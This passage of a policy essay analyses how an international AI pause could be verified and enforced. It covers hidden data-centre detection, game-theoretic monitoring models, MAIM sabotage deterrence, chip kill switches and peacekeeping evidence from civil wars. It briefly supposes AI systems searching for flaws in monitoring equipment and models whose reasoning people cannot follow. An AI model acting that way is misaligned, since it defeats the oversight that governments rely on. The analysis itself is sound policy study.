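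A ban on research would be harder still to check, since it would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

Inspecting data centres would also bring back the trade-off between transparency and security. The same chips may serve customers, run military software and train new models, so an inspector checking one kind of work might learn about the others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military side without losing its civilian value. AI is an extreme case because its military and civilian uses share the same machines. The most promising answers resemble the missile sensor of 1987. Engineers are working on cryptographic proofs that would show how a developer trained a model without revealing the model itself, though nobody has yet shown that such methods work for every kind of chip.

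### The enforcement breaking point

The main visible sign of a data centre is its cooling. One with 10,000 H100 chips, the unit in the MIRI draft, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller clusters are less conspicuous. The table shows what an observer would see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a simple calculation of how long each cluster would need for a forbidden training run, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second. The four proposals that set a ceiling on training runs put it between 10^24 and 10^27 operations.

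| Hidden H100s | What an observer might notice | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | Over 300 years |

Under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, the clusters that satellites miss are too slow to matter. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a job that took 10^27 operations will take about 1.4 × 10^24 after six years, and a thousand hidden chips could finish it in 16 days. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. They find that the search for hidden chips stops working first, at around 10,000 H100s. Monitoring declared chips and tracking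 new ones keep working longer, since inspectors already know where those chips are.

A lower limit provides a margin, though it does not make a hidden cluster easier to find. A developer that just passes MIRI's limit of 10^24 would still have to go much further to build something dangerous.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin. It comes largely from one computer program that searches satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four below that size. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, but the test involved no deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

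### How much monitoring a pause would need

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when an AI pause would stop being worth the monitoring it requires. Gan imagines two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and expects to get half of that control unless one side breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of countries that race.

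| Outcome | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: successful breakout | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| N: both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: pausing while the other breaks out | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 (T) if the other side does not notice in time. If the other side does notice, it restarts its own programme and both countries race, which gives each 1.0 (N). Staying in the pause is worth 2.5 (C). A breakout therefore brings no expected gain if the chance of discovery within the response window is at least (T − C)/(T − N), which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is also the lowest workable discount factor in the repeated game.

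In the model, discoveries occur at random, at an average rate of m a month while somebody is cheating. The chance of at least one discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires m to be at least 0.032, or about one discovery every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and each gains C − N, or 1.5, from the pause. Neither will sign if monitoring costs more than the gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. This upper bound equals the lower bound when the window is 6.9 months long. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

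The time left to answer a breach shrinks because the countries keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months. Both sides' AI stays frozen, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and so takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
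| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. By month 24, each country would get less from the pause than the 1.0 it would get by racing.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.5 months is enough and cooperation lasts to month 31.8. Gan's formulas stop applying at that point, because the pause in the example ends at month 36 and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which they never have, so the pause never starts. Cooperation also ends sooner if governments respond slowly. With a two-month delay between discovery and restart, it lasts only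 to month 10.9.

Gan also finds two ways to gain time. If the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors check this, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and the last date moves to month 25.5. An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

### Why near-equal rivals have less time

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and it has less to absorb as the gap narrows. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap narrows. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's standard price for monitoring, no agreement between such rivals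 can start, though one could at half that price.

If the two are equal in ability as well, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead on the first day. How long cooperation can last then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If it takes twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last to month 12.4, but if it takes six, no window is long enough.

This is awkward for the shared ceiling in Plan A, because equality calms the fear that one side will suddenly pull ahead but also leaves less time to answer a breach. The main example probably overstates that time. It assumes the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, while Epoch AI attributes at least 1.1 million advanced chips to China, over 5 per cent of the world's total. Chinese researchers may get less from each chip, but the gap between the two figures is large.

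### A deterred breakout can still succeed

At Gan's lower bound, monitoring makes a breakout a bad bet, but one would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, because the other side would discover it in time only 32 per cent of the time. The threat deters only a government that calculates as the model does. A government that overrated its secrecy, or cared more about control than its rival supposed, might go ahead and would probably succeed.

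More monitoring reduces the danger, but it is expensive. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require spending more than three times that gain. Gan's dates therefore show how long two governments would be willing to keep the agreement, but are a poor guide to how safe it would be.

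### What the dates depend on

The follower's shrinking window comes from a model of AI progress, with speeds and lags taken mostly from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The leader's window, fixed at 12 months, is an assumption, as are the payoffs, the risks behind them and the cost of monitoring. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 12 under the same formulas.

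The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. But in Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule, moves faster than the follower that overtook it, and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. Overtaking is therefore a threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for sabotage or coercion.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up and leaves out the security risk of inspection. Coe and Vaynman treat the money as negligible and the exposed secrets as the obstacle. They are probably right about the money. In Gan's example, monitoring takes more than half of the gain from the pause at the start, which seems far too much if equipment for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Cheaper monitoring would push Gan's dates later. But a government that feared what inspectors might learn could still act as if monitoring cost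 twice as much as in Gan's example, and at that price the pause never begins.

Fear of catastrophe made compliance more attractive in the breakout model, but here it can also weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends on the threat to restart, and a government that expects a race to end in disaster may prefer to stay paused and leave a breach unanswered. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the table with those of the underlying scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. During the first six months, no amount of inspection would deter a breakout, and the leader would need a way to respond without racing.

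## Hostages and mutual vulnerability

A government that does not want to race can still respond to a breach if it holds a hostage. A hostage is something valuable that one party places within the other's power to destroy, as security for its promise. Kings once sent their sons to live at a rival's court for this purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the nuclear balance of the Cold War as a modern version of this custom, with whole populations in place of the sons. Another economist, Oliver Williamson, applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). For example, a supplier that has to build a special factory for one customer may ask the customer to put up money that it would lose by cancelling.

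Parties to an agreement can give each other hostages by deliberately putting something they value within the other's reach, or by choosing not to defend it. The parties hold these hostages themselves, unlike a guarantee, which depends on an outsider. If one party cheats, the other can stop cooperating, as it could under reciprocity, but it can also destroy something the cheater already has. In ordinary deterrence, a state instead threatens whatever it can already reach, as the European Union did with Florida's citrus growers.

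A hostage deters cheating only if losing it would hurt the giver more than cheating would help. In the arms-limit game, a state gains 2 by cheating on a complier (T − C). If its hostage is worth 10, the state is deterred if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other side will carry out the threat.

The holder also has to want to destroy the hostage after a breach, but not to destroy or keep it before one. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally, one beautiful and one plain. He is better off sending the plain one, because the rival is less likely to want to keep her. After a breach, the holder may do nothing, because killing the hostage does not undo the breach and may start a war. A king who breaks his word may count on that reluctance.

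### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities even after suffering a first strike. Both were also developing interceptors, missiles that shoot down incoming warheads. Interceptors can make a first strike tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other's. Interceptors that could stop 80 missiles would make little difference against 1,000, but they would stop most of the 100 that survived the attack. A state with such a defence could strike first and expect little retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles.

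In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union protected Moscow, while the United States protected a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site within months of finishing it.

Each side's cities were hostages for its promise not to attack, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty added a promise not to protect them with a nationwide missile defence. This second promise was fairly easy to keep because missiles were cheaper than interceptors, so either side could cancel out a new defence by adding warheads. A defence would also take years to build and need enormous radars that satellites could see. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty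 did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The radar could not protect anyone by itself, so the United States could safely spend six years arguing about it.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The treaty ended in June 2002. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty on missiles with several warheads, which had never taken effect. The United States has since placed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia nevertheless developed weapons meant to evade American defences, and in 2018 Putin presented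 them as an answer to the withdrawal.

American and Russian cities stayed exposed after the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 because neither country could build a defence that would protect them. The owner of a threatened data centre can protect its model more easily by copying it elsewhere, so that an attack would destroy only hardware.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 three Americans proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into domination. The sabotage would be covert at first, then move to open cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja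 (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already carry out such sabotage. The leading data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

An exposed data centre is a target, but it serves as a hostage only if its owner leaves it exposed on purpose. MAIM's proponents move towards this when they ask states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage, to build them far from cities and to let rivals see what happens inside.

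The threat in MAIM comes earlier than the threat in the nuclear balance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A state that strikes first wins a prize worth V with probability π, and otherwise suffers retaliation that costs D. The strike itself costs I. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the victim, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies it. At 50 per cent the prize has to exceed 102, and at 10 per cent it has to exceed 910. Submarines keep that chance low because they are hard to find. The paper argues that an AI race has no such safeguard. A state that gets an AGI it can control dominates its rival completely, so the rival cannot retaliate. If the state loses control of the AGI, its rival suffers too.

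A response therefore has to arrive before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who compare MAIM with nuclear retaliation miss this, and that American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme are a better comparison. Wildeford and Delaney are among these critics, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, they doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could identify its attacker. These doubts are weaker objections to pre-emption, because sabotage stops a project even if nobody learns who did it. Wildeford and Delaney also ask how either country could gain a decisive lead when only months separate them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could widen a lead of months.

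A more damaging objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so a state that breaks the rule risks only what it would have given up by complying. Suppose a project costs a twentieth of what success would be worth, and rivals would stop it 80 per cent of the time. The remaining 20 per cent chance of success makes the attempt worth, on average, four times its cost.

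Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could increase the pressure in steps, and that the state would have to divert money from research to protect its project. If rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods, the state would also have reason to choose safer ones. They do not believe that a state that foresaw all this would still try to dominate the others. Their argument is more convincing about slowing a determined state than about stopping one.

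MAIM also depends on outsiders detecting some level of AI progress and stopping it there, before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. So does the proposal in a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares with MAIM. Yudkowsky wanted the members of an international moratorium to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Hendrycks and his colleagues would draw their main red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft treaty, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

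They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone can see a blackout, whereas a laboratory hands its research over to AI gradually and in private, so governments could disagree for months about whether it had crossed the line.

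Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to hold only for a time because, like a fixed limit on compute, it would weaken as chips and algorithms improved. They also worry about escalation. If AI helps laboratories protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left, and a government might hit the wrong site. MAIM also requires every important decision-maker to believe in it already, and in a crisis some may not know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would face these dangers in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would moderate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether racing or MAIM is worse.

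### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under MAIM, each state exploits whatever weaknesses it finds in its rivals, whereas Plan A would create such weaknesses deliberately. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival country and would stop working if it failed to arrive. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he recommends both methods because engineers might find a way round the codes, while a data centre's location in Mongolia is hard to fake.

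Putting the data centres abroad is meant to make destroying them less bloody. Chinese missiles landing on data centres in northern Virginia could start a world war. If Chinese troops advanced on data centres in Mongolia, the staff would probably wreck the chips to keep them out of Chinese hands, leaving the rivals roughly where they were before the deal. To help restore that earlier balance, each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had at the start.

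Plan A needs such an arrangement because it slows software progress while letting the stock of chips grow. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes the explosion about five times faster, it finds that the explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and roughly 600 times faster in 2040. The table adds a more cautious assumption.

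| If the deal collapses in | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute since 2030 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Speed-up, if ten times the compute means five times the speed | 25 | 625 |
| An explosion that would have taken a year takes | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed-up, if ten times the compute means three times the speed | 9 | 81 |
| An explosion that would have taken a year takes | 41 days | 4.5 days |

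Even on the cautious assumption, governments would have only days to act in 2040, when they might have had a year in 2030. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and regulators decide which are too dangerous to use, so a cheat could adopt every banned method at once. More companies and countries would also become able to start a fast explosion through the 2030s, and each would have reason to fear the others and to go first.

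How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster changes little. But if the risk without a deal is 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

### Detecting, destroying and choosing to destroy

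Forethought sees three problems. The victim has to detect the breach within hours or days, or the intelligence explosion may be over. The cheat could copy its models and research out of the data centres just before they are destroyed, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. By then it might also have millions of AI systems, each as able as a human expert, looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment, so Forethought wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work.

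Kokotajlo answers that Plan A would require companies to publish research as it happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could notice a breach sooner than inspectors who visited once a month. This should catch open recklessness quickly, but it would help less against a government that falsified the records, which is the case that worries Forethought.

The victim must then be able to destroy the data centres. The cheat could prepare for this by disabling the switches in its chips, disrupting the other side's military and flying in troops to guard the sites. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres and out of the host country. The arrangement is also harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres near the United States and some near China, the Americans would have to rely on China to destroy part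 of Europe's compute.

Forethought worries most about whether the victim would choose to destroy anything. A country that retaliates for a nuclear attack has already suffered the attack. But under Plan A, the victim still has its own data centres when it discovers the breach, and it can expect to lose them if it destroys the cheat's. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that NVIDIA lobbied the American government into lifting controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against such destruction.

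Destruction would not help the victim win either. By 2040 China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States 35 per cent. The chips in cold storage would be split 80 to 8 in America's favour, so after mutual destruction China would have a tenth of the American total instead of more than half.

A rough calculation shows when a government would destroy the data centres. Suppose China discovers an American breach, and let the total gains from advanced AI again be worth 1. If China responds by racing, it expects a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if there is none, a 30 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. If it destroys the data centres instead, the race continues more slowly. Say the risk of catastrophe falls to 30 per cent and China's chance of winning to 20 per cent. Destruction is then worth 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, minus the economic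 damage to China, so China will destroy them only if that damage is less than 0.02.

Suppose that Chinese leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 1, instead of as zero as in the first calculation. Racing is then worth −0.48 to them and destruction −0.16, so they would accept damage of up to 0.32 rather than race. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes the threat of destruction more credible, whereas in Gan's model it made the threat to restart a race less credible. The arrangement would be strongest between two governments that were both very afraid of superintelligence, and a new president who was less afraid could undo it.

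### The case for a costly button

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be, because governments would threaten to destroy compute over tariffs if doing so were cheap. He wants a weapon that a great power would use only if it believed it was about to lose everything, and he would leave lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy. He also concedes Forethought's main point, that a future president might announce a safe path to superintelligence and other governments might be unsure and "too chicken" to act. He regards even that as better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the dangers.

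That defence fits cases where the risk has really fallen, but it fits less well where governments hold back because destruction would ruin them, which can happen however high the risk is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the plan describes the stand-off in detail but has no decision procedures. Without an agreed way to decide what counts as a breach, each side would have to guess how much the other would tolerate.

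Some sympathisers like that the threat is indiscriminate. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin thinks letting a few powers each shut down compute for everybody is better than the usual alternative, which lets them cut off their enemies while exempting themselves. A power that shut down compute to gain an advantage over a rival would lose its own data centres too.

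### What Canada and Mongolia might want

Friedman objects that Plan A treats the host countries, which are sovereign states, as convenient locations. A sceptic whom Mowshowitz quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily seize them. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard problem as long as Canada gains enough economically. Kokotajlo says that the plan could use other countries, and that a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might want to bargain for a share in the data centres and the ability to see what they do.

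Kokotajlo also points out that hosts would gain the power to destroy the data centres, which is why he would not choose North Korea as a host. But any host could use that power for its own purposes. A Canadian government in a trade dispute with Beijing might threaten to cut the electricity, and a weak host might give way to a neighbour's demands. Williamson's king did not face this risk from third parties, because his rival held his daughter directly.

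Friedman also worries that valuable, exposed data centres would invite attack in a crisis. Each government might fear that the other was about to seize or destroy its compute, and strike first, possibly because of a false alarm. Cold storage reduces the pressure to strike first a little, since each side would have something left after an attack.

### Taking the decision away from people

Forethought suggests that the lack of will might be fixed by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a breach, without asking anyone. A state that cheated could then no longer hope that its rival would hesitate or be talked out of it by lobbyists. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, was partly similar. By most accounts, it could pass on a missile launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders, although a few officers still had to act. Such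 a system can also calm a crisis, because leaders who know that retaliation will happen even if they are killed have less reason to launch at the first warning.

The obvious danger of an automatic system is that it could act on a false alarm. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgement. Suppose the parties monitored 200 data centres, and on any given day the software had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting a breach at each one. Over ten years the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 52 per cent. If each side had such a system, one mistake could set off both.

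A cheater would also have a strong reason to attack the trigger first, and a third country might try to set it off. The plan would give AI systems control of bombs at a time when nobody knows how to make such systems reliable. It would also break Trump and Xi's November 2026 promise that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. A system that only withheld the coded message would be less dangerous, because the chips could restart once people found the error. But it would not stop a cheater that had secretly disabled the switch, so governments would still need people ready to order an attack.

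Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, the rivals would have to build more chips before they could speed up AI development, which would take a long time. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware. Another is that the ban would give up plentiful compute, which allows large models whose written reasoning people can read. Smaller, more efficient models might reason in a form that nobody can follow.

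Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers his own version. He argues that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm, and that new methods are more likely than bigger versions of current models to break existing safety techniques. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with software because it would be easier to change course. Governments could later allow more hardware, but if they had already let it multiply, they would have to persuade its owners to destroy it.

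## Outside guarantees in the settlement of civil wars

With hostages, the parties enforce an agreement themselves, but they can instead rely on an outside guarantor. The case for a guarantor is strongest in civil wars, because the parties usually lose their own means of enforcement when they settle. According to Walter, 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended when one side destroyed the other, drove it out or forced it to surrender.

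### Why the two sides cannot bind themselves

Enemies in a civil war can often agree on terms, but carrying them out is harder. Of the 41 civil wars that Walter studied, 17 reached serious negotiations, and 16 of those produced at least a draft ceasefire.

A state that makes peace with another state keeps its army, so a betrayal may not leave it much worse off. After a civil war, a reunited country can normally have only one army, so the rival forces have to give up their weapons and the territory they hold. While they do, neither can punish a breach or be sure of surviving an attack. Each side knows the other could exploit this, so even a sincere promise is hard to believe, and a small violation can look like the start of an attack.

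Disarming in stages delays the point at which a group can no longer defend itself alone. Walter argues that every plan reaches that point, and that an opponent only has to wait for it. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance, since former enemies will staff them.

A small chance of betrayal can prevent a settlement. Suppose a rebel group values fighting on at 1 and a lasting settlement at 3, and counts its destruction as a loss of 50. With a 5 per cent chance of betrayal, the settlement is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 50, or 0.35, which is less than 1, so the group fights on. It would sign only if it put the chance below about 4 per cent. If a guarantor's troops could limit the loss to 5, the group would sign at any chance below 25 per cent. A guarantor can help by protecting the victim, even if it never punishes the side that cheats.

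### Walter's evidence

Walter counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Civil wars with serious negotiations, 1940–1990 | Settlement succeeded | One side eventually won |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Without one | 2 | 9 |

If guarantees made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 440 tries. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the argument quite well. Hired or loosely attached fighters did most of the fighting in both wars, so the parties could buy these fighters' loyalty and had no armies of their own to disband.

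To check whether outsiders had offered guarantees where peace was likely anyway, Walter looked at what the parties argued about. They often settled the political questions first and then could not agree on who would protect them. The Nigerian government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a share of public jobs and mainly Ibo police in Ibo areas, but the rebels still feared a massacre and refused a ceasefire. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and form a joint army, but never did so after Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) reports that Walter's follow-up study of the same 17 wars linked progress in carrying out agreements directly to the arrival and departure of foreign troops.

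The record of six successes in six overstates how reliable outside guarantees are, because it leaves out a promise that outsiders broke. Three African states promised Chad a peacekeeping force in 1979, but it did not arrive on time and the new government collapsed within months. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee. That is reasonable for testing whether protection works, but parties deciding whether to disarm have to judge a promise before they know if it will be kept. The five-year test is also generous. Sudan's 1972 settlement counts as a success although it broke down after eleven years, and Lebanon's 1976 settlement counts as one although most histories date the end of that civil war to 1990.

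### What makes a guarantor believable

Walter gives three conditions for a credible guarantee. The guarantor needs a reason of its own to keep the promise, such as investments, an alliance or old colonial ties. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish either side for breaking the agreement. It must also show its resolve, for example by stationing troops where an attack would hit them.

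Britain met these conditions in Zimbabwe in 1979. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, had said he would rather let the white government hold every seat in parliament than let it keep the army. The rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office. Many of the rebels' assembly camps were near the borders of Mozambique and Zambia, so they could escape if the other side attacked. White settlers kept control of the air force and could hold British citizenship, which gave them a way to escape too.

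Britain was not neutral, and many people thought it favoured the white settlers. Walter thinks this bias helped, because it made a frightened minority feel safer. Guarantors could also send fewer troops when the settlement itself protected both sides. In Sudan in 1972, the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise was enough because the south got its own government and half the posts in the army command stationed in the south. By contrast, Lebanon's vague agreement of 1958 needed 14,000 American troops.

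A guarantor has its own commitment problem, because it may not want to keep its promise when the time comes. The theoretical paper *Enforcing Peace Agreements through Commitment Technologies* shows how outside sanctions can lose their force when the countries paying for them gain little from peace or find them too expensive. The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to Rwanda to support a peace agreement signed in 1993. After the genocide began in April 1994 and soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council cut the force to about 270.

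The size of the force may matter too. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, compares Angola in 1991 with Mozambique in 1992. Both had full peace agreements and UN monitoring, but war resumed in Angola while peace in Mozambique lasted about twenty years. The UN had sent Angola a few hundred unarmed observers and Mozambique more than 6,000 soldiers. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, argue that the number and type of personnel affect how long peace lasts, whereas earlier studies could examine only whether a mission was present. But a large force does not guarantee lasting peace. Angola got several thousand peacekeepers after a new agreement in 1994, and war returned in 1998.

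### How much peacekeepers reduce the risk of war

Walter's six cases are too few to show how large the effect is. Fortna estimated it from 115 spells of peace. A simple count of these is misleading, so she used a survival model that controlled for how each war ended, its length and death toll, the number of factions, and the country's wealth, exports, army and past democracy.

For the whole period since the Second World War, the risk of renewed war was about 30 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present, though this difference could be due to chance. After 1989, when such missions became common, the risk was almost 70 per cent lower. With that reduction, a peace with a 10 per cent yearly risk of failure would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting ten years if the peacekeepers stayed throughout, compared with 35 per cent without them. This estimate counts a mission's effect only while it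 is present. When Fortna also counted peace that held after missions left, the reduction rose to 84 per cent.

Only 51 cases since 1989 had enough data for this analysis, which is few for a model with so many variables. Fortna also points out that historians are more likely to have missed short ceasefires where there were no peacekeepers to record them. Including those ceasefires would probably make peacekeeping look more effective.

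The results for different kinds of mission are harder to square with Walter's theory.

| Type of mission since 1989 | Estimated fall in risk | Missions | Wars that resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 81% | 7 | 1 |
| Lightly armed troops | 86% | 8 | 3 |
| Troops with many civilian staff | 53% | 7 | 2 |
| Forces authorised to impose peace | 43% | 12 | 5 |

Walter expects unarmed peacekeepers to do little good unless someone has promised to use force, but in Fortna's results the weakest missions did at least as well as the strongest. One explanation is that unarmed observers go only where both sides accept them, and those sides may already want peace. Fortna's controls cannot fully remove this bias. Another explanation is that observers calm fears by showing each side that the other is complying, which requires no threat of force. Both may be true, and with so few missions of each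 kind, the ranking of mission types is uncertain.

Later research has mostly found that peacekeeping helps. Walter, Howard and Fortna, who reviewed it in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), accept that the studies have well-known problems but think researchers should now ask how, when and why peacekeeping works. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård simulated different UN policies for 2001 to 2013 in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*. They estimate that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have cut major armed conflict by up to two-thirds, compared with sending no missions. This spending would have averaged about $15 billion a year, nearly twice the UN's peacekeeping budget of 2015–16.

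A newer and less encouraging study, *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026), compared 34 peace agreements from 1989 to 2012, half of which succeeded. It found that no single condition was necessary for success. By its scores, 12 of the 17 successful agreements and 12 of the 17 failures had strong international assistance.

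This equal split shows that agreements can last with little outside help, as in South Africa after 1993. It does not show that outside help is useless, since outsiders tend to get involved in the harder cases. Kumek and colleagues also find that power-sharing and outside help are not enough unless the agreement includes wide reforms or the parties carry out most of its terms. This finding is partly circular, because a return to war also stops the parties from carrying out the terms.

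### The case against stopping wars early

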